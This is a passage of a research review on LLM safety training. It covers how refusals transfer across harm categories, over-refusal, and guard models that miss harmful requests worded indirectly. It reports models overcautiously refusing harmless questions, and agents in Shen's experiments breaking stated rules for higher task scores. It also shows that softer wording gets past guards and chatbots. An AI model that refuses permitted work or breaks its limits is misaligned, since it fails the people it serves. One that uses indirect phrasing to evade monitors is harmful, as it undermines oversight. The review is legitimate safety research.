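| Other harmful content | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| All prompts | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |

Only two of these figures come from strict hold-outs: the 39% for harassment training tested on chemical and biological prompts, and the 20% for illegal-acts training tested on misinformation. Del Pinal and colleagues removed anything involving weapons from the harassment examples and anything involving misinformation from the illegal-acts examples. For the other figures, some training examples may also belong to the test category, since harassment is often illegal.

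Both strict results show a lot of transfer, but leaving the category out still made the models less safe on it. Broad training with the same number of examples brought harmful answers down to 10% and 9% in those two categories. No model trained on either category alone, so broad training has to serve as the baseline, which gives transfer ratios of about 0.67 and 0.86. Results also varied with the constitution. Across the four models trained on illegal acts, the rate of harmful answers on misinformation ranged from 13% to 29%.

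Training on examples of illegal acts also helped across more categories of harm than training on examples of harassment. This may be because many of the test prompts in every category describe crimes. For example, one of the chemical and biological prompts asks where to buy party drugs, which is closer to an ordinary request about breaking the law than to insults or bullying.

Transfer seems to have failed for copyright. Del Pinal and colleagues left HarmBench's copyright prompts out of the test because even their broadly trained models did badly on them. The averages in the table therefore omit a category on which all the models would have looked worse. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few good copyright examples, though they also say the constitutions may be the cause. The poor results fit Li and colleagues' finding that models phrase refusals about intellectual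 property differently from most other refusals.

### Choosing a few hundred examples

Broad training worked better than narrow training when both used 500 safety examples, so a developer who can use only a few safety examples might want to spread them evenly across categories. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They chose the safety examples at random, in equal numbers from each harm category, or in equal numbers using only examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. A reward model scored answers to 700 harmful prompts in 14 categories from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). With no safety examples, the score was 2.37.

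| Safety examples added | Random | Equal categories | Equal categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The number of examples mattered much more than how they were chosen. Fifty examples hardly helped, while 250 random ones more than halved the score. Balancing the categories made almost no difference at 100 examples and lowered the score by 0.16 at 150. Restricting the balanced set to refusals lowered it by a further 0.23 at 100 examples and 0.13 at 150. The margins of error at these sizes are mostly around 0.1, so the smaller gains could be noise, although balanced refusals also beat random selection in four other models that Pham and colleagues tried. By 1,000 examples, the advantage of balanced refusals had nearly disappeared, and the models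 were refusing harmless requests more often.

This experiment provides little evidence about transfer, because every method drew on the same pool and no category was excluded. Even a random sample of 150 probably includes most of the categories. It compares even coverage with uneven coverage, but a developer with no data for a category faces a different problem.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) chose examples even more carefully. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left about 41,000. They sorted these into eight categories and wrote a safety policy for each. They then gave each request and the relevant policy to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which wrote an answer. GPT-4o graded the results, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three criteria. The team then removed examples from the most common categories and sources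 until 1,000 remained.

Fine-tuning on these examples raised the average rate of safe answers on four benchmarks from 36–68% to 90–96% across five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. SafeChain, an older dataset with 40,000 examples, brought the two smallest models only to about 71%. When Wang and colleagues used 1,000 of their own lower-graded examples, the same two models reached 76% and 84%, compared with 90% and 93% for the best examples. The quality of the answers therefore explains a good part of the gain, and the written reasoning in the examples may too.

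STAR-1 includes examples from all eight harm categories, which limits what it can show about how little data safety training needs. Wang and colleagues treat diversity as one of their main principles, but their main comparisons vary the quality and reasoning of the answers, not the mix of categories. We can't tell from these comparisons how well 1,000 examples from four categories would protect against harms in the other four.

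The models also became overcautious. Two of them answered an average of only 69% of the harmless questions in *XSTest*. Wang and colleagues then expanded the training set with up to 915 harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones. The models then answered 78% of the harmless questions, but their average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### When refusal spreads too far

A much larger version of this problem appeared when López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to refuse only part of a topic in *Safety for Whom? Boundary-Aware Self-Distillation*. (Han and colleagues' study of smart-glasses assistants has the same main title but is unrelated.) The model was meant to refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election, as a civics tutor might need to do.

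The training used a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers. Qwen3-8B received about 40,000 harmful political requests with an instruction to refuse. A separate classifier checked that each answer was a refusal, and the model was then trained to give the same answers without the instruction. After one attempt per request, about 20% still had no acceptable refusal, and these may have been the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.2%.

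The version trained on this fuller set of refusals, with no harmless examples, changed as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful political requests | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks | 26.3% | 0.14% |
| Refusals of harmless questions in *XSTest* | 2% | 74% |

The third row suggests that the model had learned to refuse almost anything that sounded dangerous. This could explain why, in the first two rows, training on political manipulation appears to protect almost perfectly against harms of every kind. Some of the improvement may still be real transfer, but these figures don't show how much.

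We should expect something like this from a dataset that contains only refusals. It has no examples of requests the model should answer, so a model that refused every request would fit it very well, although Qwen did not go quite that far.

López-Ávila and colleagues got better results when they trained another version of the model with the missing contrast. They added about 5,000 harmless political requests written as counterparts to harmful ones on the same subject. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%. That is a good tradeoff for most uses, though a developer who cares mainly about stopping propaganda might disagree.

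General harmless examples also helped, particularly when Qwen wrote the answers. One version refused 15% of the *XSTest* questions with answers from another dataset and 5% with Qwen's own, though unsafe answers rose modestly with the latter. The main experiments cover one topic and one model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But near-zero harm rates are hard to interpret well beyond these experiments, including in the privacy result of Zong and colleagues and the harm rates that Del Pinal and colleagues report.

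### Limits that carry over between agent tasks

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, to test whether an agent that learns to respect limits in one job will respect different limits in another. The training also rewarded agents for getting work done, which made refusing everything a poor strategy.

Shen built tasks in which the instructions state a rule, such as a cap on the use of an outside service, but breaking the rule earns a higher score than any permitted strategy. Shen then trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning. One was rewarded only for its task score, while the other received the same reward minus a fixed penalty whenever it broke a rule at any point in the task.

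In the main transfer test, both versions trained only on validation tasks, in which the agent repairs software and publishes evidence that the current version works. Shen then tested them on 32 new allocation tasks, in which the agent must use resources within an authorised limit. The version trained on task score alone broke the rules for profit in 45.2% of runs (28 of 62), and the version trained with the penalty did so in 27.4% (17 of 62).

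When Shen relaxed the limits on the allocation tasks, the penalty-trained agent did more useful work than the other agent, scoring 0.646 against 0.572 on Shen's measure. This suggests that the penalty did not simply make the agent overcautious. The test checks for overcaution better than most of the chatbot experiments do, because an agent that avoided violations by doing nothing would have scored badly.

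However, the transfer is far from complete. The agent broke no rules in 48 runs on validation tasks, where the penalty had applied during training. The test is also small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 1 to 34 percentage points if the 62 runs were independent, but they are not fully independent because most tasks appear twice.

Also, the 45.2% comes from a model that training had pushed towards breaking rules, not from the original model. In a separate experiment with tasks that use an outside service, the original model broke the rules in 27% of runs. Training on task score alone raised this to 75%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 8%. Part of the gap on allocation tasks may therefore be harm that training would have caused without the penalty, rather than an improvement on the original model.

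Shen found a stronger result with agents trained on resource tasks and tested on releasing finished work, where the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. The version trained on task score finished the job without a violation in 53.1% of runs, compared with 89.1% for the version trained with the penalty. Shen also moved the same tasks into warehouses, financial settlement, manufacturing and public services, where the advantage ranged from 12.5 to 50 percentage points.

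These tasks were all built the same way, and all state the rules openly. The agents may have learned a general habit of checking instructions before acting, which would be valuable but is a different skill from noticing a harm that nobody has mentioned.

### Were the held-out harms really new?

The models' pretraining data already covered the held-out harms, so the experiments withheld only examples of how to respond to them. This is the right test for many practical purposes, because a developer whose safety dataset has no self-harm examples will still be training a model that was pretrained on text about self-harm. But the results provide little evidence about harms that first appear after pretraining, such as a new kind of scam.

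Earlier safety training is a more serious problem. LLaVA had some, and Qwen3-8B already gave safe answers to about three quarters of the general benchmark prompts before López-Ávila and colleagues started. In both cases, the new examples could have strengthened existing behaviour. Del Pinal and colleagues best avoid this problem, because they started with a model that gave harmful answers 92% of the time. Using models that others have modified to stop them refusing, as Kumar and colleagues did, would take less work, but such a model might quickly relearn its old refusals once training begins.

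Categories overlap, so examples of a harm can remain in the data under other labels after its own label is removed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which studies whether different harms share internal mechanisms, addresses this problem. A language model first assigned every applicable category to each example. The researchers then manually removed examples of the test category from the training data and examples of the training category from the test data. They skipped any pair of categories that left fewer than 50 examples.

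Even after such filtering, the training and test prompts may look alike. Zong and colleagues used one automated procedure to write the questions for both their training and test images. The Aya study rephrased prompts from one collection for training and drew its test prompts from the same collection. A model could learn to recognise the style of a researcher's harmful prompts in any category. LLaVA's poor results on images after text-only training show how much a change of format can matter. In a milder example, STAR-1's 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 98–99% of prompts on two benchmarks of direct harmful requests, but to 88% on WildChat, a set of real user conversations.

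Most of the test prompts also state the harm openly. The local prompts in the Aya study come closest to testing inferred harm, because a reader may need to know who the Badjao are to recognize the harm. But none of these experiments trained a model only on stated harms and then tested it on requests like the one about the lost job and the bridges. Transfer to such requests could be much weaker.

### The experiment that is missing

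The most useful evidence would be a full matrix, with a row for each training category and a column for each test category. Nobody seems to have published one. Del Pinal and colleagues come closest, with two training categories and six test categories.

Suppose a team chose eight categories and collected 500 training requests for each. They would start from a single model without safety training, remove overlapping requests, and have the same writer or model produce all the safe answers. They would then train eight copies of the starting model, each on one category plus the same set of ordinary helpful examples. The diagonal of the matrix would show the effect of direct training, which the team would need to calculate a transfer ratio for each pair of categories.

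The team should also train eight models with one category missing from each. Single-category models show which harms are close to each other, but a model with one gap is more like what a developer would release. Weak transfer from fraud alone to self-harm would be less worrying if training on the other seven categories together made a model handle self-harm requests safely. Each of these models should train on 500 safety examples in total, so that it doesn't benefit from more data. Two more models would serve as comparisons, one trained on all eight categories and one on harmless examples only. The second would show whether fine-tuning of any kind changes the results.

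People who have not seen the training prompts should write the test prompts, stating the harm in half of them and implying it in the rest. Each harmful prompt should have a harmless counterpart on the same subject. Using more prompts makes the measured rate of harmful answers more precise. If a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), where n is the number of independent prompts. With the 21 harassment prompts that Del Pinal and colleagues used, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences in their harassment row. With 400 prompts, it is 1.5 points.

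The experiment would need a manageable amount of computing. Training 18 models three times each, to measure random variation, would take 54 runs. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples in 45 minutes on eight modest graphics processors, and at that speed all 54 runs would take about 40 hours. Writing the tests would be harder. Eight categories, each with 400 harmful prompts and 400 harmless counterparts, would require 6,400 prompts, and someone would have to check them all for overlap.

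## Tests that separate harmful words from harmful meaning

Most test prompts in the training experiments state the harm openly, often in alarming words, so good scores on them don't show whether a model has learned to respond to the words or to the harm. Paired prompts can separate the two. When both prompts in a pair carry the same harm in different wording, any difference in the model's behaviour must come from the wording. Other pairs change the harm but keep almost the same wording, and a model that treats both prompts alike isn't responding to the difference in meaning.

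Models' high scores on ordinary safety tests understate how much their refusals depend on wording. One recent open model answered 2% of a set of harmful requests when they were stated bluntly and 53% when the same aims were only implied.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

For *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, so they also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts, changing as few words as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. A model that refuses both has probably reacted to the word "kill", and one that answers both has missed the harm.

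Röttger and colleagues use the clearly unsafe counterparts to check the results on the harmless questions, not as a full safety test. Every prompt is a single English sentence, so a model could separate these pairs well and still fail on a harm that takes a paragraph of context to recognise. The questions have been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen them, or close copies, in training.

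### How harmless phrases come to trigger refusals

Alarming words are not the only cause of over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that safety training also attaches refusals to the harmless parts of harmful requests. One of their examples is a user who asks for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The account runs as follows:

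1. The request has a harmful part, the deception, and several harmless ones, such as asking for help, making a video and promoting a product.
2. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal. Nothing in the pair indicates which part made refusal the right answer.
3. The model becomes more likely to refuse when it meets any of these parts, including the harmless ones.
4. An honest request for help with a product video then has enough in common with the training example to set off a refusal.

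Xue and colleagues call the harmless part of a harmful request a refusal trigger. To collect triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request without the harmful content, and kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o did not refuse to answer. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then wrote three more versions of each trigger, each less similar to the original trigger than the one before.

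They tested these prompts on a version of Llama 3 that someone else had modified to stop it refusing, before and after new safety training. All the prompts in the table are harmless.

| Harmless prompt | Refused before training | Refused after training on refusals only | Refused after training with 20% of the weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Same content, different words | 3% | 100% | 71% |
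| One detail dropped | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Several details dropped | 2% | 96% | 45% |

Rewording a trigger made almost no difference to refusals, but changing its content did. This suggests that the model had learned to refuse a kind of situation rather than simply memorising phrases, but had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. After training, it refused 45% of even the least similar prompts, up from 2% before.

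Xue and colleagues also looked at hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For each harmless prompt in a separate test set, they measured how close its hidden states were to those of the most similar triggers. Refused prompts were closer to the triggers than answered ones. This fits the account but may be partly circular, because they compared states at the end of the prompt in the later layers of the network, where a model may already be preparing its answer. The model in this experiment refused about 95% of the triggers, so any prompt it was about to refuse might have similar hidden states for that reason alone.

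A stronger test changes the training data. Again using the modified Llama 3, Xue and colleagues turned the triggers into 248 harmless training examples with helpful answers and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

| Measure | Before safety training | Refusals plus 22,000 ordinary examples | Refusals plus 248 trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
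| Refused general harmless requests | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Refused school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Did not refuse harmful requests in *SORRY-Bench* | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The 248 examples worked much better than the 22,000, though they reduced safety modestly. When the team built the harmless examples from less similar versions of the triggers, refusals of general requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, so the similarity seems to matter. The political propaganda experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues also suggests this, since harmless counterparts on the same subject sharply reduced over-refusal.

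However, a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is a weak baseline. Arithmetic has little in common with harmful requests, so something other than refusal triggers probably went wrong in that training run, and part of the improvement may come from avoiding it. Even with the fix, the model refused far more than it did before safety training. Trigger examples reduced safety more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, the share of *SORRY-Bench* requests the model did not refuse rose from 8% with ordinary examples to 25% with trigger examples. All these figures come from searching answers for standard refusal phrases, which can miss a polite evasion or count a useful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal.

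### The same request, stated more or less openly

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) kept the harm fixed and varied how openly each request stated it. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model complete a set of three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it in charged language. Two other models checked that every version asked for the same thing, and human annotators confirmed this on a sample, though they were not very consistent in telling direct versions from blunt ones. The model that wrote the versions declined to rewrite requests in the most sensitive categories, so the results leave out some of the worst harms.

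Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, received each version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. It answered 12 requests (2%) in their blunt form, 71 (11%) in their direct form and 340 (53%) in their indirect form. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered more requests in every form but showed the same pattern. Gemma answered 9% of the requests in the benchmarks' original wording, close to its rate for direct requests. Ordinary benchmarks may therefore be a poor measure of how a model handles implied harm.

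Charged language explains only a small part of the difference. Removing it, by moving from blunt to direct wording, added nine percentage points, while moving from direct to indirect wording added almost 42. Gemma seems to have depended much more on a plain statement of the aim than on charged language.

Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt and answered in a softer form, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Some leniency toward indirect requests seems reasonable, because a model has only the text to go on and people with innocent reasons probably ask indirectly more often than they ask bluntly. But the harmful answers would have been useful to someone with bad intentions, whatever share of the people asking had them.

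Companies often put a guard model in front of a chatbot to catch harmful requests that the chatbot fails to refuse. Karne tested four guard models, setting each to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past the guard in a form that Gemma answered.

| Guard model | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Missed, of 344 |
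|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

The guards and the chatbot are weakest on the same wording, so the guards add less protection than you would expect from their scores on blunt requests. Combining guards helped little. Pairs that flagged a request whenever either guard did were no better than the best single monitor at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

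To test whether the guards were reacting to bluntness itself, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal activations without changing the text. Qwen3Guard originally flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. It flagged 100% of them after Karne added the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions of requests. A random change of the same size had no effect. When Karne calculated the difference from harmless requests instead, the flag rate still reached 96%. This is one intervention on one guard, but the results are hard to explain unless the guard treats bluntness as a sign of harm.

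The table breaks down results for the indirect versions by harm category. The last column is the rate at which the four guards together caught requests that Gemma refused, divided by the rate at which they caught requests that it answered. A value of 1 would mean that the two rates were equal.

| Harm category | Requests | Answered by Gemma when indirect | Guards' catch rate, refused relative to answered |
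|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and non-violent crime | 121 | 69% | 1.3 |
| Cybercrime | 37 | 57% | 1.2 |
| Other | 21 | 57% | 1.1 |
| Violence and weapons | 122 | 52% | 1.8 |
| Misinformation | 79 | 51% | 1.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 130 | 50% | 1.8 |
| Illegal goods and drugs | 91 | 42% | 1.3 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 37% | 1.5 |

Gemma answered indirect fraud requests at nearly twice the rate of indirect sexual ones. A test with only blunt requests would have missed most of this gap, because Gemma answered just 12 of those across all categories. Even if all 12 had concerned fraud, the failure rate for blunt fraud requests would have been 10%. Some differences between harm categories may therefore appear only when a test includes implied harm.

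The last column is above 1 in every category, so the guards' weakness is not confined to a few topics. But the categories are broad, and Gemma may have answered the milder requests within each one, so severity could still explain part of the pattern.

### What retraining a guard gained and cost

Karne then trained Qwen3Guard to ignore wording, using 450 of the requests and keeping the other 197 for testing. Comparing results across the different training sets shows what the guard learned from each kind of example. All figures are percentages.

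| Training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless *XSTest* questions flagged | Harmful prompts caught on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 |
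| As above, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52 |

The first column covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in their indirect form. The guard caught nearly all of them after training on harmful requests at all three levels. But every indirect request in this training set was harmful, and the guard also began to flag 16% of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels mostly fixed this, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones.

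False alarms on harmless questions with alarming words were harder to remove. They rose from 0.4% to 13.7% even when Karne used only the original wording, because alarming words appeared almost only in the harmful examples. The final version brought them down to 4.8%, still 12 times the starting rate. It also lost some of the gain on other benchmarks, particularly on harmful requests framed persuasively.

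Karne also tried a more obvious fix, adding 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a public collection of safe requests that resemble harmful ones. When the harmful examples were in their original wording, the guard's detection of indirect harmful requests fell from 42% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect, so the guard apparently learned that indirect requests are safe. When the training set already had both harmful and harmless requests at all three levels, adding the OR-Bench prompts did not lower performance on Karne's own test, but it eliminated the improvement on other benchmarks.

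Xue and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from harmless lookalikes, probably because the two halves of their data matched better. They made each harmless example from a harmful one in the same training set, so the two shared a subject and a style. The OR-Bench prompts had their own style, and most training examples in that style were labeled harmless. But Xue and colleagues did not test their models on indirect harmful requests, so their fix might have a similar drawback that their benchmarks didn't measure.

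A developer auditing a preference dataset would want to know whether each way of phrasing a request appears in both harmful and harmless examples. A model could train on many fraud examples and still learn little about implied fraud if every example mentions fraud openly.

### Aims that a model has to infer

In Karne's indirect requests, a careful reader can find the harmful aim in a sentence or two. Fu and colleagues tested a harder case, where a model must combine information from different parts of its input to work out the aim. They tested 15 general models and two versions of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that other researchers had given extra safety training. One version was trained on Wang and colleagues' STAR-1 data, and the other with a method called SafePath. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the harmful aim.

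| Model | Unsafe answers, aim stated | Unsafe answers, aim inferred | Refusals of harmless *XSTest* questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| With SafePath | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

Both kinds of training removed every failure on stated aims. On inferred aims, SafePath removed about three quarters of the failures and STAR-1 about a third, so the training carried over only partly. Both models also refused more than a third of the harmless *XSTest* questions. They became much more cautious about alarming words but still missed many harms when the aim was not stated.

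The two models refused harmless questions at similar rates but differed greatly when they had to infer a harmful aim. General caution is therefore unlikely to explain all of SafePath's advantage, but it could explain some, since Fu and colleagues do not report how often the models refuse when the aim they must infer is harmless.

To test whether models fail to refuse inferred aims because they can't work them out, Fu and colleagues gave three of the general models harmless aims to infer in the same way. The models were correct in at least 95% of cases. But on harmful aims in the longest inputs, one of the three, Gemini 3 Flash, gave safe answers only 2–14% of the time. It could evidently put the information together, but usually did not treat the result as something to refuse.

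More reasoning raised GPT-oss-120b's safe rate on the longest inputs from 12% at its lowest reasoning setting to 63% at its highest. The written reasoning of a smaller model in the same family gives some idea of why. At the low setting, it failed to recognise the harm in 73% of its answers, and in another 20% it gave a warning or showed some concern but complied anyway. At the high setting, these shares fell to 13% and 10%. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches an answer, but the pattern suggests that failure to notice the harm was the bigger problem.

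Fu and colleagues also found larger differences between harm categories when models had to infer the aim. Averaged over the 15 general models, the share of safe answers ranged from 91% to 98% across seven categories when requests stated the aim, and from 33% for cybercrime to 62% for harassment when models had to infer it. Some categories have very few requests (two for copyright), but cybercrime has 28 and harassment 11. As in Karne's results, a test that used only stated harm would have made the categories look much more alike than they are.

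### Harms that have no telltale words

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that the most serious online harms are acts, such as tricking someone into sending money, cutting a person off from friends, or grooming a child. These acts often involve no dangerous words. Research on chat logs of convicted groomers describes praise, small talk and requests for secrecy. The same message asking a child not to tell their mother about a conversation could come from a predator or from an older sister planning a surprise, and only the sender and the context distinguish the two.

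Sabadin and colleagues conclude that a system which judges harm by vocabulary will flag harmless people whose speech resembles abuse and miss abuse that sounds polite. They also conclude that behaviour should be easier to recognise across languages than vocabulary, because people ask for secrecy or demand payment in every language but use different words.

Dialects provide good evidence of the first mistake. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In another test they cite, four hate-speech detectors correctly passed only about 18–40% of harmless sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur about their own group. The same detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data included plenty of friendly swearing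 but very little friendly use of slurs.

Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on public hate-speech tests in eleven languages. The hateful statements contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to criticise it. Each system's score is the probability that it ranks a random hateful statement above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The keyword list doesn't rank statements, so its score, like the human one, is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful statements and the accuracy on harmless ones.

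| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Across all eleven languages, the systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the human annotators had called 55% of the harmless statements hateful. The larger guards were much better than the small one in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi, so the gap between languages grew with guard size. Excluding Hindi, PolyGuard made both kinds of mistake most often in Arabic, where it flagged 69% of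 harmless statements and missed 16% of hateful ones, compared with 61% and 1% in English.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still classify statements largely by their form. This is true by design for the keyword list, and the toxicity classifier does little better. The conclusion is less convincing for the larger guards. The hateful statements contain no slurs or insults, and the keyword list could not separate them from the harmless ones, so a score of 0.87 in English must reflect more than a list of bad words. A system that performs worse than people may rely on surface features, but it may also use meaning and do so badly, especially in languages it handles less well. The test was also outside the guards' intended use, which is judging requests to chatbots.

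Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that their bigger claim, that systems built to recognise behaviour would be fairer across languages, remains untested. They note that nobody has published suitable paired tests for grooming, coercion or scams. All three authors disclose ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells tools for detecting harmful behaviour. Their argument about grooming seems to me to describe the harm correctly, but their experiment is about hate speech and can't show how well current systems handle grooming.

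Robot tasks provide a cleaner example of harm that the action itself doesn't reveal. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) gave simulated robots ordinary kitchen tasks and varied only the reason. For example, putting cream cheese in a bowl is harmless unless the purpose is to make a dog sick. Three guard models flagged 92–98% of the instructions that stated a harmful purpose explicitly, but only 0–6% of those that implied it. Human annotators recognised 82% of the implied ones, so the harm was not too vague for people to notice, though they also called 10% of the harmless instructions harmful. One robot model completed the task about 95% of the time whatever the reason. The test covers only five tasks and 51 reasons.

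### Do models respond to meaning as well?

One objection is that modern models do understand harm, and that these tests exaggerate the role of words because they consist of cases chosen because words mislead the models. The evidence supports much of this objection.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best measurement of the effect of words alone. They took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that kept the meaning. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that the team expected to have no influence changed refusals by at most two points, so the drop was not just random variation between answers. But the team chose the most influential word in each prompt, and an average word would matter less. One would also expect words to have an unusually large effect on prompts that a model has wrongly refused.

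The other experiment added an unrelated alarming word to each prompt, and its results are harder to interpret. In a follow-up that added especially alarming words to harmless prompts, nearly 99% of the refusals included discussion of the added word as if it were part of the request. The model may have been responding to the meaning of the whole prompt, including the word that the experimenters considered irrelevant. If so, some of the apparent effect of vocabulary is an effect of meaning.

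By contrast, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* measures the effect of meaning most directly. Its small experiment varied words and harm independently and found that refusal depends primarily on harm. The paper also tested a classifier on *XSTest*, where both safe and unsafe questions contain alarming words. The classifier, which reads a model's internal activations and was trained on other prompts, gave the unsafe questions an average harm score of 0.49 and the safe ones 0.21. It ranked a random unsafe question above a random safe one 79% of the time, so the activations carry information about meaning. But the same classifier gave harmful prompts phrased like its training data an average score of 0.97, and the drop to 0.49 on *XSTest* shows that it still depended heavily on style.

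Comparisons between languages also support the reply, because translation changes nearly every word. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the internal direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in a multilingual model was nearly the same in English and several Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. This result would be unlikely if the model recognised harm only from English vocabulary. However, the internal change that accompanied a refusal was almost unrelated to the harm direction, so sharing that direction across languages does not guarantee equal protection in each one.

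Karne's measurements inside Gemma show the reply's main weakness. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. Its internal harm signal was lower for the softer versions by 3.8 times the signal's normal variation among harmless prompts. The requests themselves had not changed, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed. The softer wording therefore lowered Gemma's own measure of harm, rather than simply making Gemma more likely to answer while the harm signal stayed the same. The most likely explanation for these results together is that models do respond to meaning, but much more reliably when it is stated explicitly.

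## Overt and covert bias after safety training

Researchers have probably compared stated and implied forms more often for social bias than for any other harm. Overt bias appears when a prompt names a group, for example by asking what Black people are like, while covert bias appears when the prompt only hints at the group, through a dialect or an indirect task. Safety training has often reduced overt bias, but there is little evidence that it reduces covert bias. Researchers disagree about why, and some tests of covert bias may partly measure something else.

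### Matched-guise probing

The best-known test comes from sociolinguistics, where researchers play people recordings in two dialects and ask them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the method to text and called it matched-guise probing. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The test has three steps:

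1. Put the tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as one about what a person who says this "tends to be".
2. Record the probability that the model assigns to each adjective on a list, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", as the next word.
3. Do the same with the translation and compare the two probabilities.

The association score for a trait is

score = average over all pairs of log [p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | Standard American English)]

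If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the original tweet and 0.1% after the translation, that pair contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model links the trait more strongly with African American English. The prompts never mention race and the two versions mean the same thing, so the difference must come from the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When the prompt named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly with them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt used African American English without mentioning race, the top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Further checks suggested that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard writing could explain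 the results.

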